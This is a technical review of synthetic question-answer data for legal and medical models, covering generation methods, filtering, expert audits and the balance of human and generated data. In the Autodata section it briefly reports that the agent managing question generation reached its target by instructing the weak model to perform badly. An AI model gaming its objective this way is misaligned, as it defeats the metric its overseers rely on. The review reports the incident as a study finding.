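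Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because lucky guesses raise multiple-choice scores even before training, which leaves less room for improvement. If each question had four options, correcting for chance as in the tax-law quiz, with pₑ at 25%, would put Gemma's accuracy at 56.0% before training and 66.8% after. The gain would be 10.8 points, still far below 39.6.

The training may also have taught Gemma a skill that multiple-choice questions hardly measure. Gemma practised finding a rule and explaining how it applies, whereas a multiple-choice question only requires a model to recognise the right statement. If Gemma did learn this skill, the larger gain would be real and useful to a client.

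The judge could also have contributed to the result, since model judges can give higher scores to answers in a particular style. The training answers are short and formal, and they cite a section. If the gold answers look similar, GPT-4.1 may have scored Gemma's answers higher for their style. Citations alone are unlikely to explain the result, because the single-prompt data also trained the models to cite sections and raised Gemma's score by only 9.8 points.

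Knowing who wrote the test questions would help settle this, but the paper doesn't say whether it was lawyers or a language model, only that the team created the test sets and never used the graded data to build them. That rules out reusing training examples, but a model could still have written the test questions from similar prompts. The paper describes LegalMC4 as the test on unfamiliar material, which suggests that the Civil Code questions were closer to the training data. The comparison with GPT-5 fits this. Gemma slightly outscored GPT-5 on open questions about the Civil Code, but trailed it by 3.7 points on multiple-choice questions about the same code and by 22.7 on open LegalMC4 questions. But genuine specialisation in statutes could produce a similar pattern.

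These results can't show how much each explanation contributes. To learn more, researchers could have lawyers grade a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them, and could test the models on questions from other sources. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, includes 129 questions from ministries' FAQ pages on three laws. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) has 596 exam-style cases and 531 shorter reasoning tasks in German law. The FAQ questions are probably closer to what clients ask, and the exam cases are a better test of applying rules to facts.

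### Checking quotations in Korean law

A program can check part of a legal answer without a second language model. In *LEGALMIDM*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the full text of Korean statutes and asked for questions, answers and the provision behind each answer. A program then searched the statute for the quoted provision and discarded the example unless it found the same words.

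This check is easy to run and catches invented provisions, but it doesn't test whether the provision supports the answer. An answer that quotes a general rule correctly but ignores the exception in the next sentence would pass.

Jang and colleagues also compared three ways of handling the provision in training. On 100 multiple-choice questions from legal experts, accuracy was 64% when training used only the question and answer, 65% when the input also included the provision, and 56% when the model had to write the provision after its answer. The judge's score on open questions was also highest with the provision in the input and lowest when the model had to write it.

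The team chose to supply the provision with the question. On multiple choice, this version answered one more question correctly than the version without the provision. The reported scores are slightly optimistic because the team compared the three formats on the same test questions it used to evaluate the final model. All three versions used the generated examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much those examples helped.

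### Finding new sentences for old questions

Thousands of companies answer the same questions in their privacy policies, each in its own words. In *Retrieval Enhanced Data Augmentation for Question Answering on Privacy Policies*, Parvez, Chi and colleagues (2022) therefore kept the human-written questions and searched other policies for sentences relevant to them, instead of writing new questions.

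They worked with PrivacyQA, where a model has to pick out the sentences in an app's policy that bear on a question. A policy has about 138 sentences on average and only about five are relevant, so the model sees few positive examples. Back-translating the relevant sentences through Chinese lowered F1 by three points. The search worked in four steps:

1. A retriever, trained on PrivacyQA, turns each question q and sentence p into embeddings and scores the pair by their dot product, Q(q) · P(p).
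2. For each of 1,350 training questions, the retriever selects the ten highest-scoring sentences from about 600,000 in the policies of popular Android apps.
3. A filter, trained on the same data, reads each question and sentence together and discards the pairs it considers irrelevant.
4. The program repeats this with other language models and adds all the remaining pairs to the training set.

The retriever can process the sentences in advance, which makes it fast enough for a large collection. The filter is slower but more accurate, so it runs only on the sentences the retriever selects.

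For the question "do you sell my photos to anyone?", the search found a sentence from another policy saying that the app doesn't collect or transmit information that identifies the user. This is a valid example only because the task in PrivacyQA is to judge whether a sentence is relevant, since a user can't learn from one company's policy what another company does with photos. The paper also counts a sentence about organ donation requests as a correct result for this question, which seems generous.

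| Training data | Final model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivacyQA only, 2019 baseline | BERT | 44.3 | 36.9 | 39.8 |
| PrivacyQA only | PBERT | 51.2 | 42.7 | 46.6 |
| PrivacyQA only | SimCSE | 48.4 | 41.4 | 44.7 |
| With unfiltered sentences from three retrievers | SimCSE | 22.2 | 54.4 | 31.4 |
| With filtered sentences from three retrievers | SimCSE | 47.4 | 50.5 | 48.9 |
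| With filtered sentences from two retrievers | SimCSE | 51.0 | 48.7 | 49.8 |

PBERT is BERT trained further on 130,000 privacy policies, and SimCSE is PBERT after another round of training on the same policies. The paper reports a gain of ten points over the 2019 baseline, but about half of that came from using a better model. When SimCSE was the final model both with and without the added sentences, adding them raised F1 by 5.1 points. The same comparison with PBERT showed a gain of only 1.7 points, from 46.6 to 48.3. Human experts reached an F1 of 68.9.

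The variety of the sentences mattered more than their number. About 4,000 filtered sentences from two retrievers gave a better result than 13,000 from one (49.8 against 47.9). The different retrievers had selected mostly different sentences, with fewer than 1% in common. Anyone repeating the experiment should check that the collected policies don't include newer versions of those in the test set.

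### Small models and a few dozen examples

Italiani and colleagues generated questions without human examples. They had the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 write a question and a one-sentence answer about each of several thousand short texts. The texts were summaries of American civil rights lawsuits and passages of up to four sentences from privacy policies. The team kept a question only if a keyword search for it returned its source text in the first ten results. That left 3,854 examples for training, 481 for development and 483 for testing.

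The filter removes vague questions, but it also favours questions that repeat the document's words. The generated questions average about 28 words, against about nine for the human-written questions in PrivacyQA, so they probably don't sound much like a client's.

The team also trained the small models to recognise a wrong document. In 654 training examples where the keyword search had ranked the wrong document first, the team paired the question with that document and changed the answer to "Please provide the correct document." When a model gives this reply, the system tries the next search result. This increased the share of generated test questions that the best small model, Flan-T5-large (780 million parameters), answered using the right document, from 83.0% to 90.5%.

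On those questions, Flan-T5-large scored 67.0 on ROUGE-1, which measures shared words much like F1. Starling, the best of the larger models, scored 58.7 with no training on this task. But the same generator had written the training and test questions, which gave Flan-T5-large an advantage. On 431 questions from PrivacyQA, Starling led by 38.2 to 35.2, though Flan-T5-large did better on some other measures. Flan-T5-large was also about eleven times faster. The comparison covers models from 2023 with up to 13 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how small models compare with the best general models of 2026.

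When Flan-T5-large was trained on smaller samples of the generated data, 20 examples were enough for it to overtake Starling on the generated test, and a few dozen were enough on two of four measures on PrivacyQA. In a separate comparison of prompts, training on data from 100 documents gave a combined ROUGE score of 30.9 on PrivacyQA, against 31.3 with the full training set. A model trained on so little data seems unlikely to learn much law, and probably learns to answer in one sentence taken closely from the document, which also scores well on the test. A lawyer could also check every example in a set that small.

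Italiani's team also fine-tuned the model on 344 PrivacyQA questions and tested it on 44 others. ROUGE-1 rose from about 35 to 85.4, and to 90.1 when the model had trained on the generated data first. Something other than legal skill must explain the rise from 35 to 85. The gold answer was always the longest relevant sentence, a pattern the model could learn quickly. PrivacyQA's test questions also cover only eight policies, so the same sentence may well have been an answer in both the training and test sets. With only 44 test questions, the further gain of 4.7 points is weak evidence that the generated data helped.

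### Adjusting questions to the model

The most elaborate method here changes the questions based on how well a model answers them. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Meta in which Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, writes training questions for a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B. The 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 serves as the strong model for comparison.

For computer science, the system keeps a question only if the strong model averages at least 0.65, the weak one scores below 0.5 and the gap is at least 0.2. That rule would have been a poor choice for law. When questions about court opinions and other legal documents were generated with a single prompt, the strong model averaged 0.717 and the weak one 0.159. Most of these questions would have passed, but they were too hard for the weak model to learn from.

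The reason lies in the training method, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, a judge scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. In simplified form, the signal for each answer is:

signal = score of the answer − average score of the group

If all the answers to a question score zero, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from it. Answers that score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 give signals of −0.2, 0 and +0.2.

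The legal version therefore has no fixed thresholds. The generator writes a question and a list of weighted grading criteria from a summary of the document. The weak model answers five times and the strong model three times. A judge, also Kimi-K2.6, looks at the scores and either accepts the question or suggests a change, such as asking the model to apply a ruling step by step instead of reciting it. Accepted questions took about five rounds on average. The process made the questions easier for the weak model, raising its average score from 0.159 to 0.283, while the strong model's average stayed near 0.7. It also made the weak model's scores on each question more varied.

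The team trained the weak model on 2,800 questions from each method and tested it on the 500 legal tasks in *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark in which experts wrote the tasks and the grading criteria. GPT-5 graded the answers for the scores below, which run from 0 to 1.

| Model | All legal tasks | 250 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, no further training | 0.280 | 0.167 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, single-prompt questions | 0.377 | 0.253 |
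| Qwen3.5-4B, adjusted questions | 0.441 | 0.315 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, no further training | 0.404 | 0.277 |

Trained on the adjusted questions, the small model outperformed one about a hundred times its size on both sets of tasks, whether GPT-5 or Kimi-K2.6 graded the answers. Because experts wrote the test, this result is better evidence than a score on questions from the generator. About 60% of the gain came from the single-prompt questions, and adjusting them added the rest.

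Some of the advantage of the adjusted questions may come from other differences between the two sets. The adjustment process accepted questions from only 2,800 of 7,800 documents, which may have been the ones best suited to clear questions, while the single-prompt set was a random sample from 5,700. Adjustment also shortened the average question from 1,569 characters to 900, closer to the length of the PRBench tasks. The judge also received statistics on how models scored on PRBench, which don't reveal the test questions but let information about the test influence the training data. A cleaner experiment would withhold those statistics from the judge and use the same documents for both sets.

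In some runs, the agent managing the process reached its target by changing the weak model's prompt to tell it to be weak, so Kulikov and colleagues added constraints to prevent this. A good score from the strong model doesn't guarantee that the legal content is correct, since both large models could share the same outdated interpretation of a rule.

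## Filtering out wrong or useless examples

Generators produce some wrong examples however carefully a team writes the prompt, and they usually produce too many examples for experts to read them all. Most teams therefore filter the examples automatically and ask experts to check at most a sample. Filters can also do harm by discarding correct examples along with wrong ones.

### Round-trip filtering

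Round-trip filtering keeps a generated question-answer pair only if a model that hasn't seen the answer gives the same one. Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019) used it in *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, with a generator that picks the answer before writing the question. In their example, the passage reports that Boston played in the first modern World Series in 1903. One model picks "1903" as the answer, and another writes a question asking when the Red Sox first went to the World Series. A third model, given only the passage and the question, also answers "1903", so the pair stays.

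The team used two generators, each of which produced one question-answer pair from each of 8 million Wikipedia passages. The filter kept 2.4 million pairs (30%) from the first generator and 3.2 million from the second. In a small manual check, 39% of 46 kept pairs were correct, against 16% of 44 discarded ones. If those shares hold for the first generator, about 23% of its pairs were correct before filtering (0.30 × 39% + 0.70 × 16%), and the filter discarded nearly half of the correct ones. Even so, models trained on the filtered pairs outperformed models trained on unfiltered ones.

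### A batch of 1,000 pairs

Today's generators make fewer errors, but the filter works the same way. The table shows what happens to 1,000 pairs as they pass through it. All the starting numbers and agreement rates are assumptions.

| Type of pair | Before | Filter model agrees | Kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, easy question | 600 | 95% | 570 | 30 |
| Correct, hard question | 200 | 55% | 110 | 90 |
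| Wrong through a slip | 150 | 10% | 15 | 135 |
| Wrong through a misreading | 50 | 90% | 45 | 5 |
| All | 1,000 | | 740 | 260 |

A slip is an error that a model is unlikely to make twice, such as marking "apixaban after a scan" as the name of a drug. A misreading is an error it tends to repeat. For example, "metoprolol held" in a ward note means the staff have stopped giving the drug, but a model that doesn't know this use of "held" will list metoprolol as a current drug every time.

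Filtering lowers the error rate from 20% to 8.1% (60 of the 740 pairs kept). Misreadings make up most of the remaining errors, up from a quarter before filtering. Of the 260 discarded pairs, 120 are correct, and 90 of those have hard questions, so the share of hard questions among correct pairs falls from 25% to 16%.

If e is the error rate before filtering, w the share of wrong pairs that pass and r the share of correct pairs that pass, then:

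error rate after filtering = ew / (ew + (1 − e)r)

In this batch, w is 30% and r is 85%. If they were equal, the filter would shrink the dataset without making it more accurate.

A failed match doesn't show what is wrong with a question-answer pair. In *Building a Human-Verified Clinical Reasoning Dataset via a Human LLM Hybrid Pipeline* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 answered medical questions again after people had corrected them. A wrong answer could mean that the question was ambiguous, too tricky or beyond the model's knowledge. Ambiguous questions should be removed, but hard ones may be among the most useful in the set, so it is better to have an expert review the failures than to delete them all.

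### Matching rules, repeated attempts and different models

Requiring identical answers is as strict as scoring by exact match. In *Prompting-based Synthetic Data Generation for Few-Shot Question Answering*, Schmidt, Bartezzaghi and Vu (2024) kept a pair if the two answers had an F1 of at least 80%. If one answer is "atenolol 50mg daily", this rule accepts "atenolol 50mg" as the other and rejects "atenolol 25mg daily". However, a ten-word answer with one wrong number still has an F1 of 90%, so the rule keeps the pair.

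If a single match is enough to keep an example, allowing more attempts makes the filter more lenient. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues allowed eight attempts and dropped only 7.7–8.4% of their multiple-choice examples. Suppose a stored answer is wrong and the model picks it on 10% of attempts. The chance of at least one match in eight attempts is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. Under SAGE's rule, which requires at least two matches in three attempts, the chance of keeping the example would be 2.8%.

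A filter can also require the model to be confident in the stored answer. *Generate-Then-Validate* (2025) tried confidence thresholds from 20% to 95% on 6,043 multiple-choice questions. Stricter thresholds roughly halved the number of questions, and Google's Gemini model rated the remaining ones higher in quality.

A model that checks its own work will repeat its misreadings. *Improved Synthetic Training for Reading Comprehension* (2020) recommends checking with a different model, preferably one stronger than the model being trained. *VietMed-MCQ* (Huynh, Dao and colleagues, 2026) used a similar check for questions on Vietnamese traditional medicine. Llama-3.1-70B wrote 3,459 questions from textbooks, and Qwen2.5-32B answered them with the passage but without the stored answer. The filter kept 92% of them. When Qwen later answered the remaining questions without the passages, it got only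 65% right. The check therefore mainly tests whether an answer agrees with the textbook, and a mistake in the textbook would pass.

### Reviewer models

A reviewer model reads the question, answer and source text and judges whether the answer is sound. This suits free-text answers, because two good explanations rarely use the same words. The check depends on how much of the source the reviewer is given. In the German law study, the reviewer was given only the sections that the generator had used, so it could catch an invented condition but not the omission of an exception found in another act.

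*GRACE* (2026), a project on Canadian law, gave its reviewer the full statute. The reviewer had to work through it before reading the answer's conclusion, which makes it harder to just agree with a plausible argument. The reviewer also had to name a specific defect whenever it gave less than full marks. But it judged only a sample, and the team kept everything outside it, so errors there stayed in the dataset.

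Reviewers seem better at noticing invented content than at correcting misreadings. In *LegalHalluLens* (2026), a sceptical reviewer checked clauses that a model had extracted from 120 contracts. The number of invented clauses fell from 524 to 287, but errors about the content of real clauses fell only from 642 to 641. The paper attributes this to learned assumptions that the reviewer and the extractor shared.

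Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily make the check stricter. In *IndicIPR-QA*, Islam and Abulaish (2026) had GPT-4o write questions on seven Indian intellectual property acts, then compared model judges with two law graduates. One judge, Gemma 3 12B, flagged 4.2% of answers as longer than necessary. A panel of Gemma and two other models, which usually needed two matching scores to flag an answer, flagged 0.4%. Both graduates gave the lowest score for length to 36 of the 200 answers they read (18%). The graduates' sample was selected separately, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

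Judge models also miss more serious errors. The two models that checked MeditronFO's data found only one of four hallucinations that a clinician had identified, and they missed half of the factual errors.

### Rules, quotations and duplicates

Some checks need no language model. Islam and Abulaish applied nine rules to 5,721 generated pairs and removed 1,032. Of those, 1,012 were removed by two rules, which required an answer to be between 5 and 350 characters long and to cover less than 85% of the passage. The rule that an answer must appear word for word in the passage removed nothing, because GPT-4o had copied every answer correctly.

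A program can search the statute for a quoted provision, as in the Korean law study, or look up a drug in a list of licensed medicines. This catches invented provisions and drugs, but not a wrong dose of a real drug. Counting shared words is a weaker check. Anantharajan, Loganathan and colleagues (2026), in *PharmAI*, required at least 30% of an answer's content words to appear in the textbook passage, so an answer that changes 50 mg to 25 mg would easily pass.

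To remove near-duplicates, a program compares questions by shared word sequences or embeddings and keeps one from each group of very similar questions. Two questions that differ only in a dose can look like duplicates, although both are useful. Legal questions that are duplicates can also look different. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) used generated questions about changes to statutes, and 39 of the 312 that experts accepted were duplicates. These covered the same provision and amendment as another question but with different people and dates, so a comparison of wording could easily miss them.

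Near-duplicates aren't always useless in training. Word substitution produces little else, and it gave the largest gain on BioASQ.

### What an expert can learn from a sample

Suppose an expert reads 100 randomly chosen pairs and finds no errors. If a share p of all pairs is wrong, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

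(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If an expert checks 100 pairs and finds no errors, the dataset's error rate could still be about 3%, or 3,000 wrong answers in a dataset of 100,000. This limit is roughly 3/n for a sample of n pairs, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 pairs without an error. This assumes that the expert notices every error. If the expert notices only 80% of them, the limit for 100 pairs rises to about 3.7%.

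*Legal Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) describes a final audit of 50 examples per dataset, in which a single error led reviewers to recheck the whole dataset. This response is strict, but the sample is so small that a dataset with 2% errors would pass 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰).

It is also worth reading some of the discarded pairs, as Alberti's team did, to estimate how many good examples the filter removes.

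### How often generated answers are wrong

Published audits give very different rates. The table includes *MedMosaic* (2026), a set of questions about medical audio recordings.

| Source | Pairs checked | Reviewers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues | 60 | One clinician | 16.7% rejected |
| Huynh and colleagues | 500 | One medical expert, four students | 1.6% flagged, 4.2% needed small changes |
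| *MedMosaic* | 145 | Two health professionals | 4.8% rejected, 22.8% needed small changes |
| Anantharajan and colleagues | 50 | Not specified | 3% wrong, 9% partly correct |
| Islam and Abulaish | 200 | Two law graduates | 5% not acceptable to both as correct |
| *Asking For An Old Friend* | 697 | Two senior law students, one lawyer | 55% rejected |

Much of the variation in rejection rates comes from differences in what counted as a failure. *Asking For An Old Friend* required questions whose correct answer depended on which version of a statute applied. Experts rejected questions with legal errors, but also questions about purely editorial amendments and questions whose answer was the same under both versions, so a high rejection rate there doesn't mean that legal errors were equally common.

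The samples are also small. The clinician rejected ten of 60 examples, which is compatible with a true rejection rate from about 9% to 28%, and those examples came from an earlier version of the data. The PharmAI figures of 3% and 9% can't be exact, because each of the 50 pairs counts for 2%.

Human-written examples contain errors too. Schmidt and colleagues asked graduates to judge question–answer pairs about news articles. The graduates considered 10% of the human-written pairs wrong, compared with 12% of those from a generator trained on 128 examples and 20% from one trained on 16.

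### Whether filtering improves the trained model

A cleaner dataset doesn't always produce a better model, as Pappas and colleagues found when their consistency check left too few examples. *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (Samuel, Aynaou and colleagues, 2023) reports that round-trip filtering raised exact match on COVID-QA by 1.1 points when the prompt contained one example, but lowered it by 0.4 points when the prompt contained two. On PolicyQA, filtering lowered the score in both cases.

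Islam and Abulaish trained InLegalBERT, a model for Indian legal text, on several versions of their data. With all the filters, F1 was 84.11. It fell by 0.67 points when they trained on every raw pair, but rose by 0.45 when they dropped only the rule on answer length. The largest fall, 1.34 points, came from leaving out a final selection step that had removed only 227 pairs. The raw data contained those pairs and many worse ones, yet training on it lowered F1 by less, so chance is the most likely explanation. They trained only once on each version, and their main InLegalBERT model, trained separately, scored 85.02. Filtering showed little benefit even though the test questions had passed the same filters, which should have favoured the filtered training data.

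In medicine, *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) tested two ways of selecting examples with written-out reasoning. Keeping only those whose reasoning reached the correct answer preserved nearly all of the accuracy and reduced the compute needed for training. Selecting by difficulty alone lowered accuracy.

Outside medicine and law, the effect of filtering varied widely between two studies. *GraphWalker* (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching a database of linked facts. Removing the quality filter reduced exact match from 68.3% to 46.2% on one test and from 82.0% to 55.6% on another. *SPARQ* (2025), which generated reasoning problems, found that filtering helped very slightly with a small dataset and reduced performance with a larger one. Its filter favoured hard problems, which were more often invalid, but training on them did not reduce performance.

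Differences in the original error rate could explain some of this conflict. In the batch of 1,000 pairs, filtering removed 140 wrong pairs and 120 correct ones. If only 2% of the pairs had been wrong, the same agreement rates would have removed 14 wrong pairs and 147 correct ones. Filtering may therefore do more harm than good for a team with a strong generator and short, clear source texts, so the team should audit a sample before deciding whether to filter.

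### Choosing a filter

Cheap checks should run first, so that models and experts spend no time on examples that a simple rule would remove.

| Error | Suitable filter | Cost | What still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken format, or an answer of implausible length | Fixed rules | Almost nothing | Well-formed wrong answers |
| Invented provision, quotation or drug | Search in the statute or a drug list | Almost nothing once the list exists | Real provisions that don't support the answer |
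| Repeated questions | Near-duplicate search | One embedding per question, and some useful variants | The same case with new facts |
| Slips in short answers | Round-trip filtering | One more model answer per pair, and many hard questions | Misreadings that the model repeats |
| Misreadings by one model | Round-trip filtering with a different model | Running a second model | Errors that both models make |
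| Unsupported claims in free text | Reviewer with the full source | A longer model call per pair | Exceptions outside the source, and some misreadings |
| Outdated or subtly wrong medicine or law | Expert review | Minutes of expert time per pair | Errors outside the sample |

Expert review takes by far the most time. At an assumed three minutes per pair, reading 300 pairs takes 15 hours, and reading all 23,905 examples in the German graded set would take almost 1,200. People did review all 36,210 pairs in the human-verified clinical dataset, but few hospitals or law firms could spare the staff. With only a few days of expert time, a team could first read a random sample to estimate the error rate, then spend the remaining hours on pairs where two models disagree.

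## How much generated data to add, and what the alternatives are

After filtering its generated examples, a team must decide how many to use and whether to mix them with real examples or train on them first. It should also consider paying experts for more real examples, or using a current general model without fine-tuning, instead of augmentation.

### Mixing, or real examples last

Mixing real and generated examples takes a single training run, and the model trains on both until the end. But a few hundred real examples may have little effect among many thousands of generated ones. If the model trains on the generated examples first, it finishes on the real ones, which have the right wording, answer length and balance of answers. However, if there are few real examples, the model may repeat them so often that it memorises them.

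In *PubMedQA*, Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) tried both orders. Each question is about a study's findings, and the model answers yes, no or maybe after reading the abstract without its conclusion. Annotators with medical training labelled 1,000 questions, half of them for testing. A program made another 211,300 from article titles. It turned a title stating that one thing predicts another into a question about whether it does, and labelled the answer "yes", or "no" if the title was negated. As a result, 92.8% of the generated answers are "yes" and none are "maybe". In the human-labelled set, 55.2% are "yes", 33.8% "no" and 11.0% "maybe".

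The team also had a model read the conclusions and then label real questions. The table shows the results for BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical articles.

| Training data and order | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None, always answer "yes" | 55.2 | 23.7 |
| 450 real examples | 57.0 | 28.5 |
| Real, generated and model-labelled, mixed | 66.4 | 47.3 |
| Generated, then real | 66.9 | 46.2 |
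| Generated, then model-labelled, then real | 67.7 | 52.4 |
| One human annotator | 78.0 | 72.2 |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "yes", "no" and "maybe". Always answering "yes" gets an F1 of 71.1 for "yes" and zero for the other two, so its macro-F1 is 23.7.

Training on the three kinds of data in sequence, rather than mixed together, raised accuracy by 1.2 points, or about six test questions, and macro-F1 by 5.2 points. The order seems to matter mainly for the rarer answers, which is plausible because the mixed set had over 400 generated examples for every real one, and nearly all the generated answers were "yes". Three of the four types of model did better when trained in sequence, while the simplest did better with mixed data.

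Training on generated data first and real data last can work with very few real examples. Zhang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Pre-training for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, had 600 real questions about computer support. They made 115,000 more from support documents by using the section that describes a problem as the question and the section that solves it as the answer. Training on these first raised F1 on answerable questions from 36.9 to 39.7, averaged over five runs. They didn't try mixing the generated and real questions, so the result doesn't show whether training on them in sequence is better. Clinical guidelines often have fixed sections too, so the same method might work for them.

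Training on the generated examples first and the real ones last is a sensible default when the generated examples greatly outnumber the real ones or have a different balance of answers. When the two sets are similar in size and style, mixing them is probably good enough.

### BioGraphletQA and its weak baseline

Jonker, Martins and Matos (2026), in *BioGraphletQA*, generated questions from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between items such as drugs, genes and diseases. They removed items with fewer than three links, which offer little to ask about, and those with more than 100, which would appear in too many questions. They then extracted connected groups of three to five items. For example, if a group linked a drug to a protein and the protein to a disease, a question could describe the drug and the disease and ask for the protein.

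A 70-billion-parameter Llama model was given the names in each piece and the links between them, but not what relationship each link stood for. Jonker's team found that it wrote better questions when it inferred the relationships itself. The facts in a question therefore depend partly on the model's own knowledge. A filter kept 119,856 question-answer pairs, about 45% of those it checked. In a sample of the kept pairs, an expert on the team rated every question scientifically valid, but about a quarter of the answers fell short on at least one criterion.

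The team had another model rewrite some of the pairs in the style of PubMedQA and MedQA. They then trained BioLinkBERT-large, a medical version of BERT, five times on each combination of real and generated data. With 100 real PubMedQA examples, adding 10,000 generated ones raised average accuracy from 49.2% to 68.5%. With 10,000 real MedQA examples, adding the same number of generated ones raised it from 41.4% to 44.8%.

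The PubMedQA gain of 19.3 points is inflated by a weak baseline. The baseline model, trained on 100 examples, scored six points below the 55.2% that always answering "yes" would get, so it had not learned anything useful. Measured from 55.2%, the gain is 13.3 points. It may be smaller still, because Jonker and colleagues describe PubMedQA as a yes/no task. If they left out the "maybe" questions, always answering "yes" would get about 62% (55.2 / 89.0), and the gain would be 6.5 points.

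It is also unclear how much the knowledge graph contributed. Jin's converted titles, made without a language model, had already helped BioBERT reach 67.7%, though it also had 450 real examples. The generated questions may mainly have taught BioLinkBERT how to do the task. The MedQA gain is smaller but easier to trust, because the MedQA baseline was well above chance.

A model can also score well because one answer is very common in the test set. In *DocTalk* (2026), a general model and a medical one scored 93.1% and 93.5% on PubMedQA before fine-tuning, but always answering "yes" would have scored 92.8%. That figure matches the share of "yes" in the generated part of PubMedQA, so the test questions probably came from there. These scores are not comparable with published results on the 500 human-labelled questions.

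### When more examples stop helping

Jonker and colleagues got their best results with 10,000 generated examples. Adding only 1,000 often gave unstable results, and 20,000 did worse than 10,000 on PubMedQA. Pappas's team gained nothing by going from 10,000 substituted examples to 100,000, although Bai's team was still gaining slowly from additional radiology reports. These results don't support a fixed ratio of generated to real examples. In BioGraphletQA, the best ratio was 100 to 1 in one experiment and 1 to 1 in the other.

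Generated examples can lower the score when real ones are plentiful. Shetty and colleagues saw this when they added 30% generated data to their full set of real sentences. Their task was labelling the findings and body parts mentioned in radiology reports, rather than question answering.

| What the model labels | Real sentences | F1, real only | F1, with 30% generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body parts | 2,033 | 93.2 | 91.1 |
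| Findings that are present | 1,856 | 85.2 | 80.8 |
| Findings that are absent | 552 | 95.4 | 92.0 |
| Uncertain findings | 309 | 75.6 | 77.8 |

The likely cause is missing labels. The team searched the generated reports for common medical terms and found that about 53% of the terms for present findings had no label. This check ignores context, so it may overstate the problem. But recall for present findings fell from 79.2% to 72.7% while precision fell by only one point, as one would expect if missing labels had taught the model to overlook findings.

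With just 50 real reports, adding 50 generated ones of the same kind raised F1 for uncertain findings from 60.5 to 71.0. Adding 62 or 75 gave about the same score as adding 50. More data can't make up for labels that the generator always leaves out, so once the score levels off, better examples are likely to help more than extra ones.

### Spending the money on experts

In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) gradually replaced human training examples with generated ones while keeping the total the same. They used four question-answering datasets and four that involve checking claims against a text, none of them clinical or legal. Replacing up to 90% of the human examples usually reduced performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% reduced it a lot. In training sets of 5,000, including 125 human examples instead of none reliably improved performance. Even the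 fully generated sets depended on some human data, because every prompt contained three human examples.

This large benefit from a few human examples disappeared when the model was tested on a different dataset. The human examples may therefore have taught the model mainly what questions and answers look like in one dataset. If so, a hospital should have its own staff write the examples about its own records.

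To compare prices, Ashok and May fitted a curve to the scores of models trained on x generated examples:

score = a₀ + a₁ log x

They then added 200 human examples, measured the new score y, and calculated how many generated examples would be needed to reach it:

x = exp((y − a₀) / a₁)

The table gives the median number of additional generated examples. Dividing that median by 200 gives the price ratio at which the two options cost the same.

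| Dataset | Generated examples that match 200 human ones | Break-even price ratio |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, claims about Wikipedia topics | 237 | 1.2 |
| ROPES, applying a passage to a new situation | 6,006 | 30 |
| WANLI, whether one sentence implies another | 16,905 | 85 |
| FairyTaleQA, questions about children's stories | 36,901 | 185 |

On ROPES, for instance, human examples are the better buy if each costs less than 30 times as much as a generated one. (Ashok and May reverse the two prices when they state such a ratio.) Examples written by experts cost far more than that. If a doctor earns $150 an hour and needs five minutes per example, each example costs $12.50, at least 600 times as much as a generated one at two cents.

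This calculation always favors generated data, but it relies on a fitted curve that rises forever, while real scores level off. Once they do, no number of generated examples will match the human ones. Ashok and May interpret their very high figures for FairyTaleQA this way.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and generated data at equal cost. It трained models to write helpful replies and summaries using preference data, which records which of two responses is better. The paper estimated that a human example cost $1.30, based on crowdworkers' pay, and a generated one cost one to two cents. For helpful replies, $100 bought 76 human examples or about 9,800 generated ones. Most of the improvement from generated data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and then performance levelled off. Human data caught up only at $13,000 and only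 on helpful replies, where it overtook generated data for two of the three models.

Training on a small human dataset could make a model worse. One model's summaries beat the reference summaries 41% of the time before training, but only 20% after training on 230 human examples. The model needed about 6,000 examples to return to its original win rate.

Mixing the two sources at $13,000 did no better than the better source alone. This seems to contradict Ashok and May, and also *Knowledge Distillation for Low-Resource Open-source Text-to-SQL Model* (2026), which trained models to turn questions into database queries. In that paper, with 5,000 examples in total, the best results on health records and scientific data came when 20–40% of the examples were generated.

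But all of Banerjee's mixtures contained at least 9,500 human examples, so we can infer little from them about adding 200. Banerjee's evaluation may also have favoured generated data, because one language model chose the better response in that data and another graded the results. Ashok and May's evaluation may have favoured human data, because the test questions came from the same datasets as the human training examples. Medical and legal tests usually consist of questions written or checked by experts, so Ashok and May's results are probably the better guide. Those results suggest buying one or two hundred expert examples before generating thousands.

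### Using a current model without fine-tuning

BioLinkBERT's 44.8% on MedQA is very low by current standards. In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal tested fourteen models on medical questions without fine-tuning any of them. The table compares the best score on each benchmark with Qwen 3.5 9B's score. Qwen 3.5 9B is small enough for a hospital to run on its own hardware.

| Benchmark | Best of the fourteen | Qwen 3.5 9B | Human expert |
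|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 94.7% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| MedMCQA | 83.8% | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| PubMedQA | 81.6% | 80.8% | 78.0% |

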